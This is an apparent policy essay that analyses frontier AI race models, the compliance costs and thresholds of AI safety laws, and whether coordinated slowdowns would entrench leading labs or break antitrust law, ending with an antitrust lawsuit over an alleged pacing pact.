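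Stopping first is worse for a firm if it can never restart, as Fudenberg and Koh assume in *Racing to Ruin*. Either both firms stop together at the highest level that competition supports, or one stops earlier and stays behind permanently. If news of a stop also travels slowly, each firm would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. Companies that promise to pause only if their rivals do are waiting for this confirmation.

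### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

So far, both firms can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm keeps a new capability internal for a fixed time before releasing it, and that its rival learns of it only on release. A firm could then break a pacing arrangement and race unnoticed for that whole period. By the time the rival starts racing too, the firm that broke the arrangement has a lead the rival cannot close.

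If the hazard is too low for pacing in the first place, transparency does not help. If it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can last no matter how long the delay is. In between, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough. For the figures above (α = 0.6, β = 0.4, g = 0.5, r = 0.25), the paper's formula gives a maximum delay of about four months at a constant hazard of 0.11 a year, and 20 months at 0.15. So a few months of secrecy could undo restraint that is only just worthwhile, but would matter much less if companies thought the danger was large.

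The authors suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies, the first step in Amodei's proposal, could shorten the delay.

Transparency helps here but did harm in the 2013 model because Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. The teams in the 2013 model learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice, so the information can only change how much they gamble. Learning what rivals are doing can still do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, where firms also doubt whether their rival will ever stop, faster detection means a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, and restore it only once detection is fast enough.

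### Three laboratories and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify a race among three identical laboratories. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls them a scenario rather than an estimate.

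In the model, each laboratory puts 5% of its computing into safety research, chooses how much to put into capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Slowing down helps because safety knowledge accumulates over time. Without that learning, delay would only prolong exposure to danger, so racing laboratories would not choose it and a common rule would not require it.

How much must another month of delay reduce the hazard before a laboratory accepts it? With N laboratories, Gan's answer is

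Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner (assumed to be half), and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. With three laboratories, one acting alone would accept a month's delay only if it cut cumulative hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. Such a laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it adds. If a rule delayed all three together, a cut of 0.25 points would be enough, because none would lose ground to the others and the group would count all the hazard it creates.

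Nearly all of the 8.3 comes from the contest, which Gan didn't observe. Gan chose the value of κ that makes three racing laboratories put half their computing into capability research, and that half is also an assumption. This value of κ implies that a one-year lead over two rivals who are level with each other raises a laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 55%.

Under the best common rule, the period lengthens from 18 months to 69, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. That rule is close to a total pause because it leaves only 0.06% of computing for capability research. If the rule can delay arrival by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%.

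In Gan's model, adding laboratories speeds up the race. With two laboratories, each puts 11% of its computing into capability research, and the risk is 53%. With three, each puts in 50%. With four or five, each puts in everything that safety research doesn't use, and the risk reaches 81%. These results assume that the total hazard at a given research share does not grow with the number of laboratories. If each laboratory adds its own fixed hazard instead, laboratories may respond to extra competitors by doing less research, but the total risk still rises in all the cases calculated.

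Gan also compares the case where one laboratory holds back alone with the case where a rule binds all three. The last column below gives the restrained laboratory's chance of winning the prize if no catastrophe occurs. These figures are not in the paper but follow from its formulas for arrival dates and odds.

| Share of computing the restrained laboratory puts into capability research | Rivals' share in response | Risk if it holds back alone | Risk if all three do | Its chance of the prize if alone |
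|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | about 1% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | about 14% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | about 19% |

A laboratory that holds back alone achieves 27 to 30% of the risk reduction that the common rule would. In the first row, this lowers the risk of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. But the laboratory gives up almost all chance of leading, whereas under a common rule it keeps its one-in-three chance. Its rivals slow down a little in these cases, but with a smaller prize they would respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

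If every laboratory published its capability research immediately, they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set, without anyone forcing them. None could get ahead, so they would stop racing, and each would take into account all the danger its work adds. Gan calls this an ideal. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The result also depends on publishing the research itself, so it doesn't show that letting auditors see how much computing goes into safety would have the same effect.

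The industry has accepted audits. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of internal controls and outside audits that sets no limit on speed. Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race. Even if every laboratory had to raise the share of its computing spent on safety from 5% to 25%, laboratories would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54%. With the same share spent on safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to 4%.

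### Which results hold up

Gan's figures depend heavily on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points, to about 4%, instead of by 69 points. The contest for the prize then explains 44% of the gap instead of 65%, averaged over the two orders in which the causes of racing can be removed. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of κ fits the assumed speed, because impatience and the uncounted hazard alone would push laboratories to race faster than that. The fit also fails if the whole period lasts less than about 13 months. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, though those are not estimates for a full-speed race.

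The advantage of slowing down together rather than alone is much more robust, appearing in models with quite different assumptions about safety, speed and timing. The exception is when a leader faces a hazard above Fudenberg and Koh's upper cutoff. The leader then gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In most of these models, more competitors mean more danger, but this doesn't hold for every kind of harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies everyday failures, such as a chatbot producing toxic output or bad legal advice. It finds that competition among the businesses that use a model generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because the firm whose chatbot fails bears the loss itself. The company that supplies the model may still invest too little. A law that breaks up or protects large developers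 could therefore reduce everyday failures while raising catastrophic risk, or the reverse.

The models differ on whether a joint slowdown protects the leader. In the 2013 model, equal safety levels keep the competitors in the same order, but in Fudenberg and Koh's, the leader gives up its lead. Gan's laboratories start level and stay level, so that model cannot show whether a slowdown would protect a leader. None of the models describes the actual industry, where a few strong companies compete with several weaker ones that have different amounts of computing, money and patience. The main result of *Racing to Ruin* under perfect visibility does extend to more than two firms, but only if each firm sees every other firm stop.

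Governments are also largely missing from these models. Fudenberg and Koh ask what firms would do without them, and Gan assumes a common rule that binds everyone, without specifying who enforces it or whether competition law allows companies to agree on it. A penalty for racing would presumably lower α, the reward for getting ahead, and therefore lower both of Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs. Companies might then pace at hazards where they would otherwise race.

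I think the most serious omission is disagreement about the danger.

 

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know the hazard, and each knows that the other knows it. Suppose instead, with the same figures as before, that one company estimates the hazard at 0.15 a year and the other at 0.05. The first values pacing at 6.7 times its current profit and racing at 5 times, so it would like a deal. The second values racing at 10 times its current profit and will break any deal. Once it does, holding back from a tie no longer reduces the danger, so the first company races too.

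*Racing to Ruin* comes closest to covering this case, by allowing for a rival that never stops. If each firm thinks the other is likely enough to be such a rival, both race until disaster strikes, even if both would have been willing to stop. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to the end. Endless racing between two firms willing to stop becomes unlikely only when trust is high.

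## Do costly safety rules keep smaller developers out?

In the racing models, a safety rule is mainly a limit on speed. Rules also cost money to follow, and much of that cost is the same for companies of any size. A developer has to write the safety plan, test the model and pay the auditor whether the model has ten thousand users or ten million. Economists call this a fixed cost, and the claim that regulation protects large companies is based on it.

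Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 50% for one that takes in $20 million. If both sell yearly subscriptions at $50, the large company would have to charge each customer $1 more to cover the cost, and the small one $25 more. The small company can't raise its price that much when its rival's barely changes, so it needs investors to cover the loss, or it closes.

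The large company may even gain. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can profit from something that increases everybody's costs, as long as its competitors suffer more. In the example, if the small company closes and the large one can then charge $2 more without losing any of its 10 million customers, it earns an extra $20 million and spends $10 million on compliance. (A later section covers whether AI companies have lobbied for rules with this in mind.)

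If the rule exempts every company with revenue below $500 million, a small company pays nothing and has a slight cost advantage over a large one, so the rule no longer shuts it out. But companies near the threshold may now have a reason to stay below it. A company that keeps 20 cents of profit from each dollar of revenue makes $100 million just under the threshold. At $510 million in revenue it makes $102 million, less $10 million for compliance, and it needs $550 million in revenue to get back to $100 million in profit. A company that expects its revenue to settle between $500 million and $550 million would do better to stay just below the threshold. But a company that doubles its revenue every year passes through that range in about seven weeks, and it would be foolish to give up its growth to avoid the compliance cost. The threshold therefore probably matters more to slow-growing businesses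 than to AI start-ups.

### Where the laws draw the line

| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which the law presumes to pose "systemic risk"; no revenue test | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
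| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, a published safety framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same two lines as in California | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
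| Federal FRONTIER Act (proposed), lowest tier | Every developer above 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | Those that also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Published safety framework, yearly outside audit, registration | The same |
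| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier | The same |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups a third state law, Illinois's SB 315, with the California and New York laws as closely related frontier-safety statutes. Utah's HB 286, which died in the state senate, combined the $500 million threshold with one of 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). An early draft of the federal bill also used the $500 million threshold, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

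The European threshold is the most likely to burden a smaller developer. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a $10 million compliance bill would add nearly 60% to the $17 million cost of a run of 10^25 operations, 6% at 10^26, and less than 1% at 10^27. These run costs exclude staff and failed experiments, so all three percentages are too high. A developer can try to rebut the EU's presumption, but doing so also requires lawyers.

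Fines can also take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Under the EU's formula, a €15 million fine is 3% of turnover for a company that takes in €500 million, and 75% for one that takes in €20 million. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine is a flat daily amount. A company that barely met the "large" revenue test, with about $17 million a year, could owe a year's revenue for a single violation lasting 17 days. For a company that barely met the "very large" test, the violation would have to last more than four years before the maximum fine equaled a year's revenue. These are maximums, and a court would presumably consider a company's size, but investors in a small company may still worry about them.

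How many the rules cover depends on whether one counts models or companies, because a developer can release many models. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had found more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations (*Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4*). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, including 45 to 148 above 10^26. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that five to ten companies are building frontier systems in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI probably all meet the FRONTIER Act's "very large" tests.

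### How the federal bill treats smaller developers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The blogger thezvi described it in *AI #179 Part 2* as essentially a federal version of the California and New York laws. The bill's definitions favour young companies in some respects. A company leaves the lowest tier only if it meets both a revenue test and a spending test (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on research and sold almost nothing would therefore stay in that tier, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor. This would save it money, even though it might be working on the most dangerous systems.

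The bill counts the revenue and spending of affiliated companies together, so a large company can't avoid the "large" tier by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. The figures are checked every month. A company that grows into the tier has at least 90 days to publish its framework and hire an auditor, or until a year after the law passes if that is later.

The lowest tier applies to every developer above 10^26 operations, however small. This could matter to start-ups that adapt other people's models, because the bill counts the operations used in the original training run as well as in any later fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model). It is unclear whether a start-up that downloads a very large model and fine-tunes it would count as having "trained" a frontier model. If so, it would owe transparency and incident reports. These cost far less than a yearly audit,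 but a start-up with ten employees would still have to write them.

The bill lets the official in charge raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects small companies, and it answers the first criticism thezvi says he saw of the bill, that the regulator could later move the thresholds to catch open models. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on LessWrong, treats the limit as a defect because the government could not reach smaller training runs if those became dangerous. The official can still tighten the requirements for safety frameworks, which would raise costs for developers already in the "large" tier.

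The related AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers it to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A newcomer's first product would therefore start out exempt, but so would OpenAI's next one. thezvi objects that a system's first day is its most dangerous. He expects legislators to switch to anticipated revenue or to the whole company's revenue. Using the whole company's revenue would cover new systems from established firms while still exempting the newcomer's.

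Fifty different state laws would add another fixed cost, since each may require separate legal advice and paperwork. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released a new summary under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was not out by the end of the month. If states keep the $500 million exemption for their costliest duties, most of the extra work will fall on large companies.

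### What compliance might cost

The largest figure in the American debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, which estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The figure does not measure what developers pay to comply with safety rules, such as the cost of an audit.

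Compliance would cost a developer roughly $10 million a year if it employed twenty specialists at $400,000 each, including overheads, and paid outside auditors $2 million. The smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier spends about $333 million a year on AI development, so this would add 3%. For the smallest "very large" company, it would add 0.3%. Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier would cost more, but even a $100 million bill would add only 3% to that company's spending. On these figures, any company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford to comply.

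The extra cost to today's leaders is probably lower still, because they already do some of this work. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had staff documenting their assessments of catastrophic risk by 2023. A newcomer would have to build such a team, but it could copy frameworks that the leaders have had to publish.

The limited supply of verifiers might constrain developers more than verifiers' fees do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that each "very large" developer chooses and hires its own verifier. But the government must first license the verifier, which has to show technical ability and independence from the AI industry. Few organisations have both today. A shortage would affect very large developers first, since smaller developers can use unlicensed auditors, though the two groups might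 end up bidding for the same experts.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan think legislators should apply frontier rules to companies that spend above some amount each year on AI research or computing. This would replace the test of how much computation went into a particular model. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, because their products change too fast for separate rules on each one.

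Critics of compute thresholds mainly object that training computation has become a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved by "thinking" for longer before it answered, which uses computation after training. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month.

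A fixed threshold can also cover too many companies. As chips get cheaper, more ordinary companies pass 10^26 operations, and a rule meant for a few giants starts to apply to businesses that pose little unusual risk. To avoid this, SB 1047 covered models above the threshold only if the training run also cost at least $100 million.

It is also hard to decide what computation should count toward a regulatory threshold. Developers train models partly on text that other models have written, so legislators would have to decide whether to count the computation used to produce that text. They would face the same question about runs that crash and restart, and about experiments with methods that fail. If a regulated model discovers a far more efficient design, they would also have to decide whether to regulate a new model built on that design, even if training it takes little computation. Ball and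 Ramakrishnan accept that legislators could answer these questions, but different states may answer them differently, and companies could arrange their accounts to stay just below the threshold. Regulators would then have to investigate training methods in detail, at some expense to everyone.

A spending threshold is harder to game than a compute threshold. A developer might trim a training run from 1.05 × 10^26 operations to 0.95 × 10^26 and lose very little capability. It is much less likely to cut a billion-dollar research budget to save $10 million on compliance. A start-up with a clever method could also use it without falling under the rules until the company became large.

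Another reason Ball and Ramakrishnan give for looking at the whole company is that some dangers come from what it does rather than from any one model. For example, a company may fail to protect secret training methods or to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. They leave open how strict the rules should be.

A spending threshold deliberately exempts small companies, even though one might build something dangerous. A computation threshold might cover such a company. The FRONTIER Act combines the two, so a company's finances are considered only if it has passed 10^26 operations. This exempts rich companies that train only small models, but the Act still has the weaknesses of the computation test.

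### Permission before training or release

The laws described so far let a developer proceed as long as it publishes and reports what they require, whereas a licensing rule would make it wait for approval. The FRONTIER Act licenses verifiers, and developers need no permission to train or release a model, although thezvi refers to the Act's "full licensing scheme" for very large developers. The Commerce Secretary could order a frontier developer of any size to suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the orders would expire after 45 or 90 days.

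*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and a means of enforcement. Enforcement could involve a regulator with power to punish violations, or a licence requirement for releasing frontier models and perhaps for developing them. The paper warned against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly.

At first, only the leading developers would need this kind of licence, because the paper suggests starting with models that advance the state of the art. But it also predicts that regulators will learn which training runs are likely to produce dangerous capabilities, including runs no longer at the frontier. A company that in 2029 repeated a training run the leaders did in 2026 might then need a licence, with much less revenue to pay for it.

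Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell examined what it would take to regulate AI like medicines. They define *approval regulation* as a system in which the regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a firm may proceed. Most of the cost comes from the required experiments rather than the decision, so a licence fee alone would be a poor guide to how hard it is to enter the industry.

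The regulator's veto also makes firms test more, because drug companies would launch some products on weaker evidence than the FDA accepts. New medicines earn more than old ones, so even a rich company has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator that will judge its next application. The pressure weakens once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of medicines approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. A veto over the release of AI models would probably also lead to more testing before release than after, but a model can already be dangerous during training.

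Waiting hurts a newcomer more than it hurts an established firm. Suppose a start-up with only one product spends $10 million a month. During a six-month review, it would spend $60 million with no revenue. Google would lose six months of sales from one model but still earn money from the rest of its business. A company with one product also can't build a record with the regulator over many applications. Carpenter argued in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that drug regulation can protect established producers even when they have not captured the regulator.

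Approval might even work better in a concentrated industry. Carpenter and Ezell say there is no proof, but they think its success depends partly on having few enough firms for a regulator to watch. Smaller developers are also less able to carry out rigorous testing and reporting. This gives a regulator an awkward reason to prefer an oligopoly. But they expect the oligopoly to come mostly from high computing costs rather than licensing.

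The conditions for FDA-style approval of AI might not exist yet. Drug trials measure known dangers, such as liver damage, in large samples of patients. Nobody has comparable indicators for an AI catastrophe, and regulators would struggle to make sure that companies ran the tests. If the required tests are poor predictors of danger, a licence would make it more expensive to enter the market but do little to improve safety.

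### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

The closest measured evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the European Union since May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. One week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors. Concentration among the suppliers, measured by the sum of their squared market shares, rose by 17%. Websites tended to drop smaller suppliers and keep those owned by Google and Facebook.

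By the end of 2018 the overall changes had faded, although an effect remained in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. So the law favoured the largest firms, at least for a while. Part of the reason may be that a website shares the legal risk if its supplier mishandles data, and a well-known supplier seems safer.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found much larger effects on mobile phone apps. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019, the paper estimates that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. It also models how developers decide whether to launch an app and how users choose among them, and estimates that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long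 run.

The number of exits overstates the harm, because it counts an app that nobody used the same as a popular one. The drop in new apps is the more serious loss. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so when half as many appear, some of the missing ones would have been hits. The study is weakened by the lack of an unaffected group of apps for comparison, since Google's store serves the whole world and developers everywhere had to follow the law if they wanted European users.

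Both studies concern businesses that are very cheap to start. Two people can write an app in a few months, and legal fees may be their largest expense. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, not counting legal fees. The GDPR also applies to companies of almost every size, whereas SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act reserve their costliest duties for large ones. The app results therefore don't show that an AI safety law would halve the number of frontier developers. They would be a better guide if legislators extended similar duties to the thousands of small companies that adapt existing models or build products on them.

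The websites' behaviour may apply more directly to AI. A bank buying an AI system will want to know that it is safe, and a large developer can show the bank the independent audit that the law required. A smaller, exempt competitor may have to pay for an audit anyway to win the contract.

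## Would a coordinated slowdown protect today's leaders?

Even if compliance costs nothing, a slowdown can hurt a smaller developer by keeping it from catching up. Whether it does depends on the form of the slowdown. Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader and both normally advance at the same speed.

If all training stops for a year, a follower that started six months behind the leader is still six months behind when the year ends. If everyone moves at half speed, the follower needs twelve months to reach the leader's present level, and by then the leader has advanced further. If a capability ceiling bars only systems better than today's best, the follower catches up after six months at its normal speed and stays level until the ceiling lifts.

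| Rule, in force for a year | Months until the follower reaches the leader's present level | Gap after a year, in months of normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6 | 6 |
| All training stops | 18 | 6 |
| Everyone moves at half speed | 12 | 6 |
| Ceiling at today's frontier | 6 | 0 |
| Leader at half speed, follower unrestricted | 6 | 0 |

The last row describes a pact among the leading companies that the follower has not joined.

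The effect of a pause depends heavily on whether the leader and follower move at equal speeds. Suppose the follower normally moves one and a half times as fast as the leader, because copying is easier than inventing. It would catch up in a year without a pause, and a one-year pause would delay that by a year. Now suppose the leader is one and a half times as fast as the follower, because its own AI speeds up its research. Over a year without a pause, the gap would grow from six months to twelve, measured at the follower's speed. A pause would hold it at six, leaving the follower better off. This second case is more plausible if recursive self-improvement has begun, as Amodei thinks it has.

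### Prices, profits and investment

Suppose a leader who is six months ahead earns $100 million a month more than it would with an equally good rival, and spends $40 million a month on training to stay ahead. Over a year without any rule, its lead is worth $720 million after training costs. If everyone stops training, it keeps the extra income and makes $1.2 billion. At half speed, with half the training cost, it makes $960 million. Under a ceiling, the extra income ends after six months, so it makes $600 million.

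On these invented figures, a leader would welcome a stop and dislike a ceiling. But the figures leave out the new customers that better models bring in. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's profits grow faster when both race than when both slow down, as long as no disaster happens. For a company growing as quickly as OpenAI did in 2026, a year without a better model could easily cost more than it saved on training.

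Companies would still compete on price during a stop. OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level in November, and if neither could offer a better model, each would have to win customers through price, speed or service. The follower would have to charge less for an older model. A ceiling would probably lower prices the most, since more companies would end up selling equally good systems.

Investors have little reason to pay for a follower's training while a rule forbids it. A ceiling would make catching up easier, because investors would know exactly what the follower had to match. It would also make catching up less profitable, because the follower could earn nothing extra by going further and other followers would soon be selling the same thing.

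### The objections of September 2026

David Bellamy says in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that "whoever has the strongest model today" would dominate the market in an industry-wide freeze. Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI tools with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

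His objection applies to a complete stop and partly to everyone moving at half speed, but not to a ceiling, under which his institute could catch up in six months. It also assumes that the slowdown binds the institute. An American pact that did not cover it would help it catch up.

Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, expects a freeze to force smaller rivals to either sell themselves to a leading company or close. That depends on how long the freeze lasts. A start-up that loses $10 million a month and has $100 million in the bank could survive a six-month freeze, but not an indefinite one. It might last longer if it could sell products built on its existing model.

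Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to "a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" because he said it would lock in the laboratories that already have the most computing, capital and distribution. A stop or a general half speed would be a blanket slowdown, but a ceiling would avoid that part of the problem. But even if Cohere matched the best model, many customers would stay with the supplier they already use, so a leader could keep its distribution advantage under any of the rules.

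His co-founder Aidan Gomez was more concerned with who writes the rules. He did not want "a small group of commercially aligned companies" to write them under an antitrust waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. His objection applies equally to a private ceiling and a private freeze. The AI company Perplexity told NPR that scepticism is warranted whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position. This is sensible, but it doesn't help identify which slowdowns would have that effect.

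Amodei wants an agreement among companies in democratic countries, and his main answer to talk of a freeze is that he isn't proposing one. The law firm Holland & Knight describes how the agreement might work. If a model showed a certain capability, such as breaking into software by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to obtain safety certifications before developing or releasing it further. The leading developer would reach that checkpoint first and wait there while others closed the gap. The others would later have to pass the same tests, perhaps more easily if the leader had published how it passed.

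Amodei also suggested limits on the computing used for training and on the use of AI to improve AI. Who gains would depend on how the limits were designed. Setting the same computing cap for every company would restrict only those that would otherwise exceed it, which would help smaller companies. If every company had to halve its computing, their ranking by computing would stay the same.

Other supporters of slowing down do want a freeze. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has proposed that the United States and China agree to stop training and releasing new models until both can make sure that people keep control of AI. Bellamy's objection applies fully to her plan. She argues that the danger from AI matters more than who wins the race, and someone who agrees might accept a less competitive industry to reduce that danger.

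In the 2023 debate, Quintin Pope worried about AI centralising power. According to Astral Codex Ten, he would support rules that make it easier for small laboratories to catch up and oppose those that concentrate AI in a few supposedly safer companies. By that test, a ceiling is better than a freeze because it leaves smaller laboratories room to catch up.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

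Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and bare agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, meaning they don't ask whether the agreement did any harm in the particular case. For most other agreements, courts apply the *rule of reason* and weigh the benefits and harms to competition.

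Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output, since competitors would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly. A good motive would then be unlikely to make the agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence. The case closely resembles pacing, because the engineers too argued that competition itself was unsafe. In 1990 the Court also ruled against lawyers for poor defendants in Washington, who had jointly refused new cases until the city paid them more.

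Companies have much more freedom to cooperate on safety research while each decides its own timetable. They can also rely on several partial protections:

| Protection | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Joint policy statement of the two antitrust agencies (2014) | Sharing technical information about cyber threats | Agreements on pace, capabilities or release dates; lawsuits by private parties |
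| Justice Department business-review letter | One plan that companies describe in advance; the department says whether it intends to sue | Lawsuits by private parties and states |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, which courts must judge by the rule of reason; lower damages if the companies notify the agencies | Most agreements that restrict a member's own separate research |
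| Exemption passed by Congress | Whatever the text names, which could include pace | Anything outside the text |

Agencies cannot create an antitrust exemption by issuing guidance, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains. They can only say how they intend to use their own powers, although courts may find their reasoning persuasive. The article also says that developers can probably tell each other about a dangerous flaw in a model, but that they take a much greater legal risk if they agree to delay the next one.

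### The request for an exemption

Amodei asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, then said that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that he saw no need for a waiver for such talks. The two positions are compatible because companies need much less legal protection to talk about safety than to agree on how fast to develop AI.

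Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The exemption had not become law by mid-September. The companies later approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

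FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson said in September, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." At Georgetown University, he said that companies were asking for barriers that would keep challengers out and for permission to cooperate behind them. He presented this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable if the regulations are expensive for newcomers and the waiver also lets established companies divide up the market. It is weaker if the law exempts small developers and the waiver covers only safety tests. The law and the waiver would have to work together to keep anyone out, so judging either one requires reading the other.

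Other officials left more room for cooperation. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was sufficient but offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern. His department was also considering new guidance. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks the companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, went further and said that companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products".

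Kanter's point works for an ordinary defect, which a company can fix by itself. It works less well for the danger Amodei describes, because most of the benefit of slowing down comes only if rivals do too. An agreement to talk is not enough to secure that, and the existing protections cover little beyond such agreements.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. They claim that the four companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, and are seeking a court order against the agreement and damages of three times the proven loss.

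According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements, without leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' approving replies as the acceptance. They also treat his request for a waiver as a sign that he knew the plan was legally risky, and Altman's decision not to wait as evidence of intent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs date the coordination to July, when staff signed the public statement about pacing.

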